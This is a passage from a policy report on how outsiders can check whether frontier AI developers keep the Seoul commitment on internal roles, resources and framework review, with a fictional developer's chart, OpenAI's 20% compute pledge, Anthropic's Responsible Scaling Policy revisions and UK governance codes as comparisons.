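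Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance. A governance audit is the closest match for paragraph VI, because it examines who has authority to make decisions, how concerns reach senior managers, and whether release gates and overrides work as written. It is also the cheapest kind and disrupts releases least, since auditors mostly read documents, interview people and retrace past decisions. Its weakness is that an organisation can pass even if its procedures fail in practice. Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written procedures in 2017, when attackers got in through a known flaw that it had not patched.

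### Cost and speed at small companies

Some signatories are much smaller than Google or Samsung, and a developer with sixty staff can't easily maintain three separate groups. *New lines*, a commentary from the Chartered IIA, the institute's British affiliate, offers a partial answer by treating the model as a matter of roles and relationships rather than structure. People in a small company can hold more than one role, but auditors can't independently assess management work they do themselves, so the company has to get that assessment from somewhere else.

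A company can hire an outside firm to do its internal audit. Gomez and colleagues compare audit teams that are in-house, outsourced, or led by an internal chief auditor who brings in specialists. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, then shared the work with outside specialists, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. For AI developers, the main drawback of outsourcing is that outsiders see sensitive material. This is less of a concern for an audit of roles, which an outside firm could do from organisation charts, minutes and interviews without access to model weights.

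Delay is a more serious objection. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. Rushing can also hurt a company. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But those mistakes were visible, and a small company racing for customers may reasonably doubt that a hidden safety problem would hurt it commercially. Delay therefore remains a real drawback of the demanding reading. The middle reading avoids much of it, because it mostly requires clarity about who does what.

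### One developer's chart under the three readings

Brackwater is a fictional developer with 300 staff and a model that counts as frontier AI. Its safety committee consists of the chief scientist, the chief product officer, the head of security and the general counsel. Once a year the chief executive's office sends the board a summary of safety work. The board can dismiss the chief executive. The company has no internal audit.

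| Decision | Who decides | Who advises | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the risk assessment complete? | Head of evaluations | Outside testers | Chief scientist |
| Where are the thresholds? | Safety committee, by consensus | Head of evaluations | Chief executive |
| Which safeguards apply? | Chief product officer | Head of security | Chief executive |
| Can the model go out? | Chief executive | Safety committee | Nobody |
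| Should the company halt or withdraw it? | Head of deployment safety (vacant since March) | Head of security | Chief executive |

On the minimal reading Brackwater has kept its promise on roles. It has a written chart, and people hold four of the five positions.

Under the middle reading, the last row is a breach. If users discover in June that a released model is over a threshold, nobody has the job of withdrawing it. The chief executive could step in, but the chart gives that office only the power to overrule a decision, and nobody would have made one. Brackwater could fix this quickly by naming an acting head.

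Two other rows of the chart are doubtful. Because the committee works by consensus, the chief product officer alone can block a threshold for a newly discovered risk, and the chart doesn't require the chief executive to break the deadlock. The same officer chooses the safeguards and is also responsible for shipping products. Under the middle reading, that arrangement is acceptable until the record shows it failing, for instance if Brackwater releases a model without a safeguard that its own plan called for. The chief executive's control of releases is acceptable on the same terms. Brackwater can make all the repairs without hiring anyone except to fill the post that is already vacant.

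On the demanding reading, the release row fails as well, because nobody without a stake in the launch can stop it. The board is a forum in Bovens's sense, since it can question the chief executive and impose consequences, but it relies on the chief executive for nearly all its information. Brackwater would need to give someone, perhaps a new risk officer, the power to halt releases, with only the board able to lift a halt. It would also need an auditor who reports to the directors, probably an outside firm on contract, given the company's size. The chief executive would object more to the loss of control than to the fees, which would be modest next to the cost of training a frontier model.

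### How failures show from outside

Outsiders rarely see a chart like Brackwater's, so they have to rely on published safety frameworks, executives' job titles, release dates, job advertisements and accounts from former staff.

The wording of a published framework usually shows when a committee has no veto. The committee will "review", "advise" or "make recommendations", and the framework won't specify who decides or what happens when that person disagrees with the committee. A record of never delaying a release is weak evidence that a committee lacks a veto, because a careful company whose models never came near a threshold would have the same record. A former member's account of executives ignoring a warning is much better evidence. Even then, the lack of a veto breaks paragraph VI on the middle reading only if nobody else had the authority to halt the model, or if the person who had it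 let through a model that was over a threshold.

When one person is responsible for both the safety decision and the launch date, an outsider can often tell from a job title, or from an announcement in which the same executive promotes the product and vouches for its safety. Titles can mislead, so the timing of documents is better evidence. If a company repeatedly publishes its risk assessment weeks after a release, or the assessment describes an earlier version of the model, the company has probably been fitting its safety work around the launch date. A single late report may only mean slow paperwork. Listed companies also tend to disclose how they set their top executives' bonuses, so an outsider can sometimes see whether the person who approves releases earns more when products ship on time.

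A vacant role is the easiest failure to spot and the easiest to misjudge. A company may announce that its head of safety has left and name no successor, advertise the job for months, or keep a framework online that gives duties to an officer nobody can identify. But it may have appointed an acting head without announcing it. It is useful to ask the company who held the role on the day of its last major release. A job title and date of appointment would be enough without a name, and it would be hard to argue that these are commercially sensitive.

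## Checking whether resources are sufficient

A company can fill every post on its organization chart and still leave people unable to do their jobs. The head of evaluations, for example, may have a clear duty to test each model but no computing time to do it. Paragraph VI therefore asks for "sufficient resources" as well as roles. "Sufficient" is the hardest word in the paragraph to test, because doing so requires knowing what the resources are for and how to measure them.

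### What the resources are for

The phrase "to do so" is better read as requiring enough resources for the company to adhere to paragraphs I to V.

An outsider can work out which resources a company needs from what the other paragraphs require. Meeting paragraph I takes people who know how to test for dangerous capabilities, and computing power to run the tests. Paragraph III takes engineers to build safeguards and protect the weights. Holding back a model under paragraph IV takes little more than a decision, but the company must be able to afford the delay. A developer that would run out of cash if a launch slipped by three months arguably lacks the resources to meet paragraph IV, even if it has a large safety team.

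The resources must cover work on the better methods promised in paragraph V as well as today's tests. Today's tests must be finished by each release, so a skipped test is a visible shortfall. Research into better tests has no such deadline, and nobody can say how much of it is enough, so an outsider can only check whether it continues. If a company closes its only research group on testing methods without replacing it, it has probably broken both paragraphs V and VI.

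A run of releases is better evidence of whether a team has sufficient resources than any single release. A well-funded team can still make a mistake, and an understaffed one can complete a release successfully through luck and a month of weekend work.

### Four measures and what they can hide

The share of a company's budget spent on safety lets an outsider compare companies of different sizes, but it is easy to distort. Accountants have no standard definition of safety spending, so one company may count content moderation and legal advice while another counts only its evaluation team. The share also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. If training runs dominate a developer's budget and their cost doubles, the safety share will fall by nearly half even if safety staffing and testing stay the same.

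Safety headcount is similarly hard to define. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai had 20 to 30 full-time technical staff on safety, across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after the initial training, and it makes the model more useful as well as safer. Z.ai would presumably employ some of these people even if safety were not one of its goals.

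Headcount also becomes a less useful measure of resources as AI does more of the work. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 its Claude models led about 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Ten safety researchers can do far more with plenty of AI agents than without them. But some work still needs human attention. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further checks each week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. The figure doesn't show whether only 50 needed human review or the reviewers had time for only 50.

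Computing power is often the scarcest resource at an AI developer, and safety teams compete for it with researchers and customers. An annual total of the computing time a safety team received can hide when the team received it. A team that always has to wait for others may still have a respectable total for the year, even if chips became free too late to test a model before its launch. The total also combines research, testing before release, and monitoring of models already in use, so growth in one can hide a cut in another.

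The most direct of the four measures is whether the company finished each planned evaluation on time, because the other three cover only the resources that went into the work. Its weakness is that the company writes the plan, so it can drop a difficult test, run a narrower version, or move the deadline.

Even an honest company can meet its testing schedule by testing less thoroughly. Until October 2024 Anthropic reassessed its models every three months. It then changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations instead of more thorough ones. In the same revision Anthropic dropped its fixed figure of 1% of compute for elicitation,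 the work of drawing out a model's full abilities during a test, and instead required a general match to the effort an attacker would be likely to make. The new standard is better because it ties the effort to its purpose, but an outsider could have checked the 1% more easily.

The table applies all four measures to Brackwater, the fictional developer with 300 staff, over two years. All the figures are invented.

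| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $10 million of $200 million (5%) | $20 million of $500 million (4%) |
| Safety staff | 12 of 300 (4%) | 18 of 300 (6%) |
| Computing power for safety | 5 of 100 units (5%) | 10 of 400 units (2.5%) |
| Planned tests finished before release | 10 of 10 | 10 of 14 |

Brackwater could truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety spending and increased its safety staff by half, and a critic could truthfully reply that safety's share of computing power had halved. Neither statement settles whether the resources were sufficient. On the middle reading, the last row comes closest to showing this, because Brackwater planned 14 tests for a more capable model, finished ten and released it. If Brackwater cut the plan to ten tests, it would appear to have finished them all, so an outsider needs to see the plan as it stood before testing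 began. On the minimal reading, Brackwater kept its promise in both years. The demanding reading would add the cost of an auditor and of people to challenge the risk assessment, which none of the four rows includes.

### How American prosecutors test the same word

US federal judges sometimes have to decide whether a convicted company gave its compliance staff enough resources. The US Sentencing Guidelines, which they consult, allow a lower fine if the company had an effective compliance programme, meaning staff and procedures to prevent and detect crime by its own people. Section 8B2.1 requires the company to give whoever runs the programme day to day "adequate resources, appropriate authority, and direct access to the governing authority" (usually the board) or to a suitable subgroup of it. The Guidelines don't set a figure for "adequate". Under their commentary, large organisations have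 to do more than small ones, which may use existing staff. One crime doesn't prove that a programme is ineffective.

Judges have rarely had to apply this standard. In a 2022 report, the US Sentencing Commission counted 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992, of which 11 had earned the reduction. One reason is that companies with good programmes are more likely to avoid conviction. Prosecutors, who decide whether to charge a company at all, have therefore done more than judges to define "adequate" in practice.

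The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, revised in September 2024, guides prosecutors in assessing whether a programme is well designed, has the resources and power to function, and works in practice. On resources, prosecutors ask whether there are enough staff to audit, document and analyse the company's conduct and act on the results, and whether management has refused requests for resources, and on what grounds. Since the 2024 revision, they also ask whether there is an imbalance between the technology and resources a company uses to pursue market opportunities and those it uses to detect and reduce risks.

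The table turns these tests into questions for an AI developer.

| American test | Question for the developer | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate resources | Did the testers have the staff and computing power to run every test planned for the last release? | The dated test plan and the results |
| Appropriate authority | Can the head of testing claim computing time for an overdue test without the consent of the executive running the launch? | Rules for allocating chips |
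| Direct access to the board | In the past year, has the head of testing told directors, without the chief executive in the room, whether the resources were enough? | Board agendas |
| Refused requests | Which requests for staff or computing power did management refuse or cut, and why? | Budget requests and replies |
| Risk control against business | How fast did resources for testing, safeguards and security grow, compared with those for training and products? | Several years of figures on the same definitions |
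| Access to data | Could the testers work on the version that customers would get, and see the records of how people use it? | Access logs |
| Standing and turnover | How many safety staff left, and how do the rest compare in pay and rank with product staff? | Personnel records |

The comparison with business spending doesn't require equal amounts, and a developer's largest training run will usually cost far more than testing the result. The trend is more informative than the ratio. If a developer gives its product engineers fast AI agents while its reviewers still read transcripts by hand, that is also the kind of imbalance the prosecutors have in mind.

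Prosecutors judge a programme both as it was when the offence took place and as it is when they decide on charges. For a developer, the equivalent dates would be the last major release and today. Checking both matters because a company can hire quickly after bad publicity. Prosecutors also have a great advantage over anyone checking paragraph VI, because a company under investigation has strong reasons to open its files, while a journalist or researcher can only ask. It is still worth asking about refused requests, because the answer is a short list and departing employees often know what was on it.

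### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A well-known dispute over safety resources centred on refused requests. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how people could keep control of AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", over the next four years.

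Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". On 21 May, the day the companies announced the Seoul commitments, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. *TechCrunch* had published a similar account a few days earlier.

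OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer, after a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that OpenAI had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for a single team. The 2023 announcement gives this some support, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had pledged the computing power to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models. Kwon's version counts both kinds of work towards the 20%. Neither reply included a figure for the computing power OpenAI had provided.

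How much computing power OpenAI's pledge requires depends on its wording. Suppose, for example, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, so that its 20% pledge was worth 20 units. If capacity then grew to 1,000 units, those 20 units would be only 2% of it, but OpenAI could still say that it had kept its word. Keeping the share at 20% would take 200 units. Kwon described the pledge as a share of the company's computing resources, without the words "secured to date", which suggests the larger number. Even then, a company that already used 150 units for testing, monitoring and other safety work would have to add only 50.

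The schedule was just as loose. OpenAI could have provided five units a year, or one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. On the second schedule, a team that had received almost nothing by May 2024 would not have been behind. The reports of refused requests weaken that technical defence, since a company that intends to provide 20 units has little reason to refuse a request for one.

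Timing matters because safety research takes time to produce anything useful, and findings that arrive after a dangerous capability are worth much less. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. If racing ahead at full speed carried a 75% chance of catastrophe, then in the model's baseline case, taking extra safety computing power from customers and using more of it early would cut that chance to 51%. The percentages follow from Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but the reasoning about timing also applies to a real pledge.

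None of this shows that OpenAI broke paragraph VI. It made the pledge ten months before Seoul, and the pledge concerned long-term research, which falls mainly under paragraph V. A company could abandon such a pledge and still have enough resources to test its current models. The pledge does show that a percentage can sound exact and still leave open the total it applies to, the schedule, and the work that counts.

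### What companies disclose now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. It also gives Anthropic's own figures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026.

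Anthropic's 6% figure is better than no disclosure, but it covers a single week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. It is a share of the computing power used for research and development, so it leaves out the computing power that serves customers. If research and development took two thirds of a company's total, 6% of that would be 4% of everything. The figure also can't sensibly be compared with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of all the computing power the company had secured by a certain date. Anthropic cautioned, as 凤凰网 reported, that safety research usually needs much less computing power than frontier training, so the share doesn't directly measure the company's overall effort. That is a fair point, and it means 6% could be ample or far too little. An outsider would need to know what the safety teams asked for to tell which.

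Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that a new OpenAI monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which is the company's riskiest. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in OpenAI's 2023 pledge. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The time lost to such delays is also a resource, but it wouldn't appear in a safety budget or headcount.

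Better records would make such figures easier to check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, including the type of work, the user, the kind of chip and the hours, and then publish the totals. They want to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they separate capabilities work from everything else and don't single out safety. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, and estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, the error would be as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reported. Such a log could reveal that a company had quietly moved most of its chips into training, but it could miss a safety team losing half its allocation.

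Inspectors inside the company could better judge whether resources are sufficient, because they could see the test plan and the refused requests, which no published percentage reveals. Anthropic says it plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor such figures.

### Who answers for the resources

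Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to oversee the policy's implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the duty in the same words. The duty is close to the one in paragraph VI, and neither document defines "sufficient".

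The officer oversees the allocation of resources but doesn't control the budget. The policy doesn't let the officer order the company to hire testers or free up chips. However, the officer must approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, and could withhold approval until the testers had what they needed. That power is probably more useful than the duty to oversee resources. The American guidelines instead require the company to provide resources to the person in charge. An officer with the duty but no such guarantee could be blamed for a shortage that only the chief executive could fix.

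Few other companies' frameworks describe anyone who could take on the duty. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on whether their frameworks include a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without much detail. The scores are based on documents, so a company may have such an officer without saying so. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison describes an advisory group at OpenAI, review councils at Google DeepMind and named risk owners at xAI, but mentions nobody at those companies who is responsible for resources. The EU's code of practice does call for staff, money, computing power and access to information for the people who manage the risks.

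At Anthropic, a tester who thinks resources are insufficient can report it, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on such reports. A third party also reviews the company's compliance roughly once a year, but it reviews procedure, not "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that the officer had looked at the allocation without assessing whether the resources were enough.

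## Checking whether the framework is developed and kept under review

Roles and resources that suit a company when it assigns them can be wrong a year later, after it has doubled in size or handed half its testing to AI agents. This is presumably why the signatories committed to "developing and continuously reviewing" their internal frameworks.

### What the two verbs ask for

A company needs a framework in force and has to keep working on it as its models and organisation change. "Developing" could also mean drafting a framework that doesn't exist yet, which would let a signatory go on drafting forever. The main verb, "adhere", counts against that reading, and so does the requirement to review the framework, because nobody can review one that doesn't exist. An outsider can check that a framework is in force by asking for the date from which staff had to follow it. A company can give that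 date without publishing the framework.

Software can monitor AI agents around the clock, but boards don't review their committee rules continuously in the literal sense. In practice, a company can review its arrangements on set dates or after events, such as a new model, a serious incident or the departure of a risk officer. Set dates are easier to check, and they make a company look even when nothing seems wrong. But a company that reviews its arrangements only every January could release three frontier models before the next review. Reviews after events are timelier, but somebody has to decide that an event counts, and slow changes rarely trigger a review. For example, a safety team could fall from 6% of staff to 3% over two years because the rest of the company grows, without any single event to prompt one. A company therefore needs both scheduled reviews and reviews after events.

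Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) combines scheduled and triggered reviews of models. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from its models, every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Paragraph VI, however, concerns the arrangements for handling models. Anthropic promises to review those internally "regularly", without giving an interval, and to have an outside check on procedure roughly once a year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, reports that Microsoft has committed to reviewing its framework every six months. Elsewhere a yearly review is a common minimum, as in the EU's code of practice, California's statute and the UK's corporate governance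 code.

### What a review contains

A scheduled meeting doesn't show that a company reviewed its framework. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023, offers a model of how to carry out a review. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI. Under the standard, the organisation carries out internal audits at planned intervals, using impartial auditors, to check whether staff follow the system and whether it works. Top management also reviews the system at planned intervals and decides whether it is still suitable, adequate and effective.

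The standard requires managers to consider changes inside and outside the organisation, what became of decisions from earlier reviews, and evidence of performance, including audit results and failures to follow the rules. They have to decide on any changes and keep a written record. The table shows what that record might contain if the chief executive of Brackwater, the fictional developer, led a review in December.

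| Input | What Brackwater finds | Decision on record |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier decisions | The post of head of deployment safety, vacant since March, is still empty | The head of security fills it from today until an appointment |
| Changes inside the company | AI agents now run a third of the safety tests, and no employee answers for the results | The head of evaluations answers for them |
| Changes outside | Thieves have stolen a rival's model weights | The head of security reports on Brackwater's defences by 31 January |
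| Performance | The last model went out with four of 14 planned tests unfinished | The chief executive refuses a request for more chips, gives reasons, and delays the next release by a month |

On the minimal reading of paragraph VI, holding the meeting is enough. The middle reading also requires Brackwater to act on its findings, so noting the four unfinished tests and deciding nothing would be a breach. The demanding reading adds an audit by people who don't answer to the chief executive, because otherwise the person who approved the release would also judge how it went.

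ISO/IEC 42001 is only a model here, because the signatories never promised to follow it. Outside bodies can certify a company against it, but a certificate mainly shows that the company has a working system. It is little evidence of whether the company set its thresholds for severe risk in the right place. The standard also lets the organisation decide how long the "planned intervals" are.

### When a review loosens a safeguard

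The signatories promised to review their frameworks, and a review can reasonably end with a looser rule. After its first year with a safety framework, Anthropic checked its own compliance and found four shortfalls. In one, as Anthropic reported on its policy's update page, staff had finished the latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The company then extended the deadline to six months. A suspicious reader would think Anthropic extended the deadline because it had missed it, while Anthropic's explanation was that rushing made the tests worse. Both explanations fit the facts, but readers can weigh them only because Anthropic published the shortfall along with the change.

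Paragraph VI limits how far a company can change its internal arrangements. Companies review these arrangements in order to adhere to paragraphs I to V, so a change that leaves a company unable to assess its models or hold one back breaks the commitment, however carefully the company considered it. The opening lines of the Seoul commitments also commit companies to explaining any change of approach publicly. This duty applies to all three outcomes, so it covers internal governance. A company that drops an unnecessary safeguard without a public explanation may have kept to paragraph VI and still broken the commitment in the opening lines.

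SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their frameworks "without clear justification". Its examples are xAI and Google DeepMind, which both revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it said only that it "may" show vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement.

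Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing. In version 3.0, they "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also added a provision that lets it justify a release partly by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. The change closest to paragraph VI concerns who reviews these decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, but version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders no longer have a named body to ask about.

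Google DeepMind may have kept all three councils. SaferAI acknowledges that a company can simplify its public document while its internal practice stays the same or improves, and that some loosening reflects learning. But it objects that without a change log and reasons, nobody outside the company can tell which of these happened. That objection is fair under the Seoul text.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

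SaferAI names one revision that came with extensive public reasoning, Anthropic's replacement of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened with a promise "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language and separated the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do, which are mostly those it already had, from recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Those recommendations now include security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights.

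The old commitment was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and adds more if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. To compensate, it introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding safety goals.

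Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and no single company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

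Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says the old policy had begun to distort risk assessment. He argues that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the next threshold, because doing so would have triggered enormous costs or a pause. Of his reasons, this bears most on paragraph VI, since rewarding people for overlooking danger is a bad form of accountability. But Anthropic could have tried letting someone with no stake in the launch make the declaration, without dropping the commitment.

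Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will loosen their own frameworks without becoming more transparent. They also think Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its roadmap goals, or to board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They still came to view the rewrite more favourably, because they think openness about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

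Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He points out that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and wants people to judge changes on their merits. The dispute was still going in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the rewrite in a list of nine criticisms of the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. Karnofsky's concession comes closer to answering the people who had relied on the old text than Amodei's defense, which explains only why Anthropic wanted the change.

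The change log is weaker than the public argument. Anthropic's policy commits it to "record the differences from the prior draft" there. For version 2.0, in 2024, it explained eleven changes under separate headings. For version 3.0, it wrote only two sentences, which describe a comprehensive rewrite and link to the announcement. The announcement doesn't mention pausing or the removal of nuclear and radiological weapons from Anthropic's list of risks. Williams and Freund noticed the removal and found no explanation for it in the new policy. The update page has marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be nearly useless, but Anthropic could have matched each old commitment to its replacement in a table of a page or two.

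The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in paragraph IV to hold back any model it can't keep within its thresholds. That promise has no exception for competition, and Anthropic can't change it by changing its own policy. Yet the new policy includes a procedure for going ahead when industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic's argument is largely that its own models add little to it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the Risk Report. Anthropic could reply that it sets its own thresholds under paragraph II, that its approach may evolve, and that it remains free to pause. But being free to pause is weaker than being committed to it. Having the procedure doesn't break paragraph IV, but using it for a model over a threshold that Anthropic considers intolerable would.

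### Which records to ask for

The first thing to check is version numbering. Each version of the framework should have its own number and effective date, and outsiders should keep their own copies, since Meta once changed the scope of its framework without changing the number. A long list of versions doesn't prove regular review, and a review that changes nothing produces no new version, so the version log should also record reviews that led to no changes.

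A useful log lets readers see each time a company loosens a commitment. In July 2026 Anthropic recorded that it would share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, as it had previously promised. It explained that some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This weakens internal accountability somewhat, but an outsider can see the change and judge the reason. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also keeps old roadmap goals with their original wording and dates. One goal, set in February 2026 with a target of 1 January 2027, was to become as good as outside testers at finding ways around its own safeguards. Anthropic recorded it as completed on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October.

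Reasons are more convincing when a reader can compare their dates with those of releases and risk assessments. On 8 July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the new wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays steady. Crossing it can make outside review of a Risk Report compulsory. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the change, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Although the dates look suspicious, Anthropic had logged the change with its reasons. In November it also declared the threshold met, based on the models it expected to build, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports from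 a securities filing.

The last question is who approved each change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. On the middle reading, any approver with the authority to make the change is enough. The demanding reading requires someone who doesn't gain from a looser rule, so an outsider should also ask whether anyone objected and what happened to the objection. A company that keeps its internal frameworks private can still list each version with its date, the approvers' job titles and a one-sentence explanation of the change, which would reveal almost nothing useful to a competitor.

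## Corporate governance codes for listed companies and banks

Companies listed in the UK have had to publish reasons for some of their governance choices for about thirty years. The code they report against is in places as general as paragraph VI, and so are the principles that bank supervisors use. No signatory promised in Seoul to follow either text. Both are useful comparisons because regulators have had decades to add to the general language, with measures such as specific default rules, dated reports and named people, and some of these have worked better than others.

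### Three layers and a listing rule

The UK Corporate Governance Code began with the Cadbury Committee in 1992. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors and corporate reporting, now maintains it. The current edition, the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024*, covers commercial companies and closed-ended investment funds with a UK listing, wherever they are incorporated.

The code's top level consists of 18 principles. Principle O makes the board responsible for an "effective risk management and internal control framework", and under Principle A the board should ensure that the company has the resources it needs to meet its objectives. "Effective" is as open to dispute here as "sufficient" is in paragraph VI.

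The principles come with 41 provisions, many of them specific enough to check. At least half the board, not counting the chair, should be independent non-executive directors. The chair should normally leave within nine years of joining the board. Under Provision 14, the company should set out the responsibilities of the chair, the chief executive, the board and its committees in a public document agreed by the board. Paragraph VI would be much easier to check if the signatories had agreed to something similar about "roles, responsibilities". Under Provision 26, a company without an internal audit team should explain why it has none and where it gets assurance instead.

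The third layer is guidance, which is optional. The FRC stresses that there is no single way to apply the principles.

The Code is soft law, and it would have little force without a binding reporting rule from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial markets. *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report*, part of the FCA's listing rules, requires a company's annual report to state how it has applied the principles, in enough detail for shareholders to evaluate this. The company must also state whether it followed every relevant provision throughout the year and, if it didn't, which ones it departed from, for how long and why. This arrangement is usually called "comply or explain". For example, a company that keeps its chair for twelve years obeys the rule if it gives its reasons but breaks it if it stays silent.

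The principles are stricter in that companies can't opt out of one by giving a reason, though they have wide discretion over how to apply them.

### How well comply or explain works

The FRC checks a sample of 100 annual reports each year. Its latest results, published in *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), show that 39 of the 100 companies had departed from at least one provision, most commonly those on the chair's independence, the chair's length of service and the yearly review of the board's performance. According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), 73 companies disclosed a departure in the 2022 review, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025.

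The fall from 73 to 25 is probably in part a success for the Code. Many companies used to explain why they paid executives more generous pension contributions than other staff, and by 2025 only three still did. But the FRC distrusts high compliance figures. Its guidance for companies, *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026), describes several companies that claimed full compliance but had not disclosed a clear departure. When it launched the guidance in March, the FRC (2026) acknowledged that companies, investors and their advisers had come to view departures with suspicion. Companies therefore declared full compliance even where another arrangement would have served shareholders better, and filled their reports with boilerplate.

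If that is right, the rise to 39 in 2026 may be good news. It may also come from a different sample, or from the new edition of the Code, which the FRC reviewed for the first time that year.

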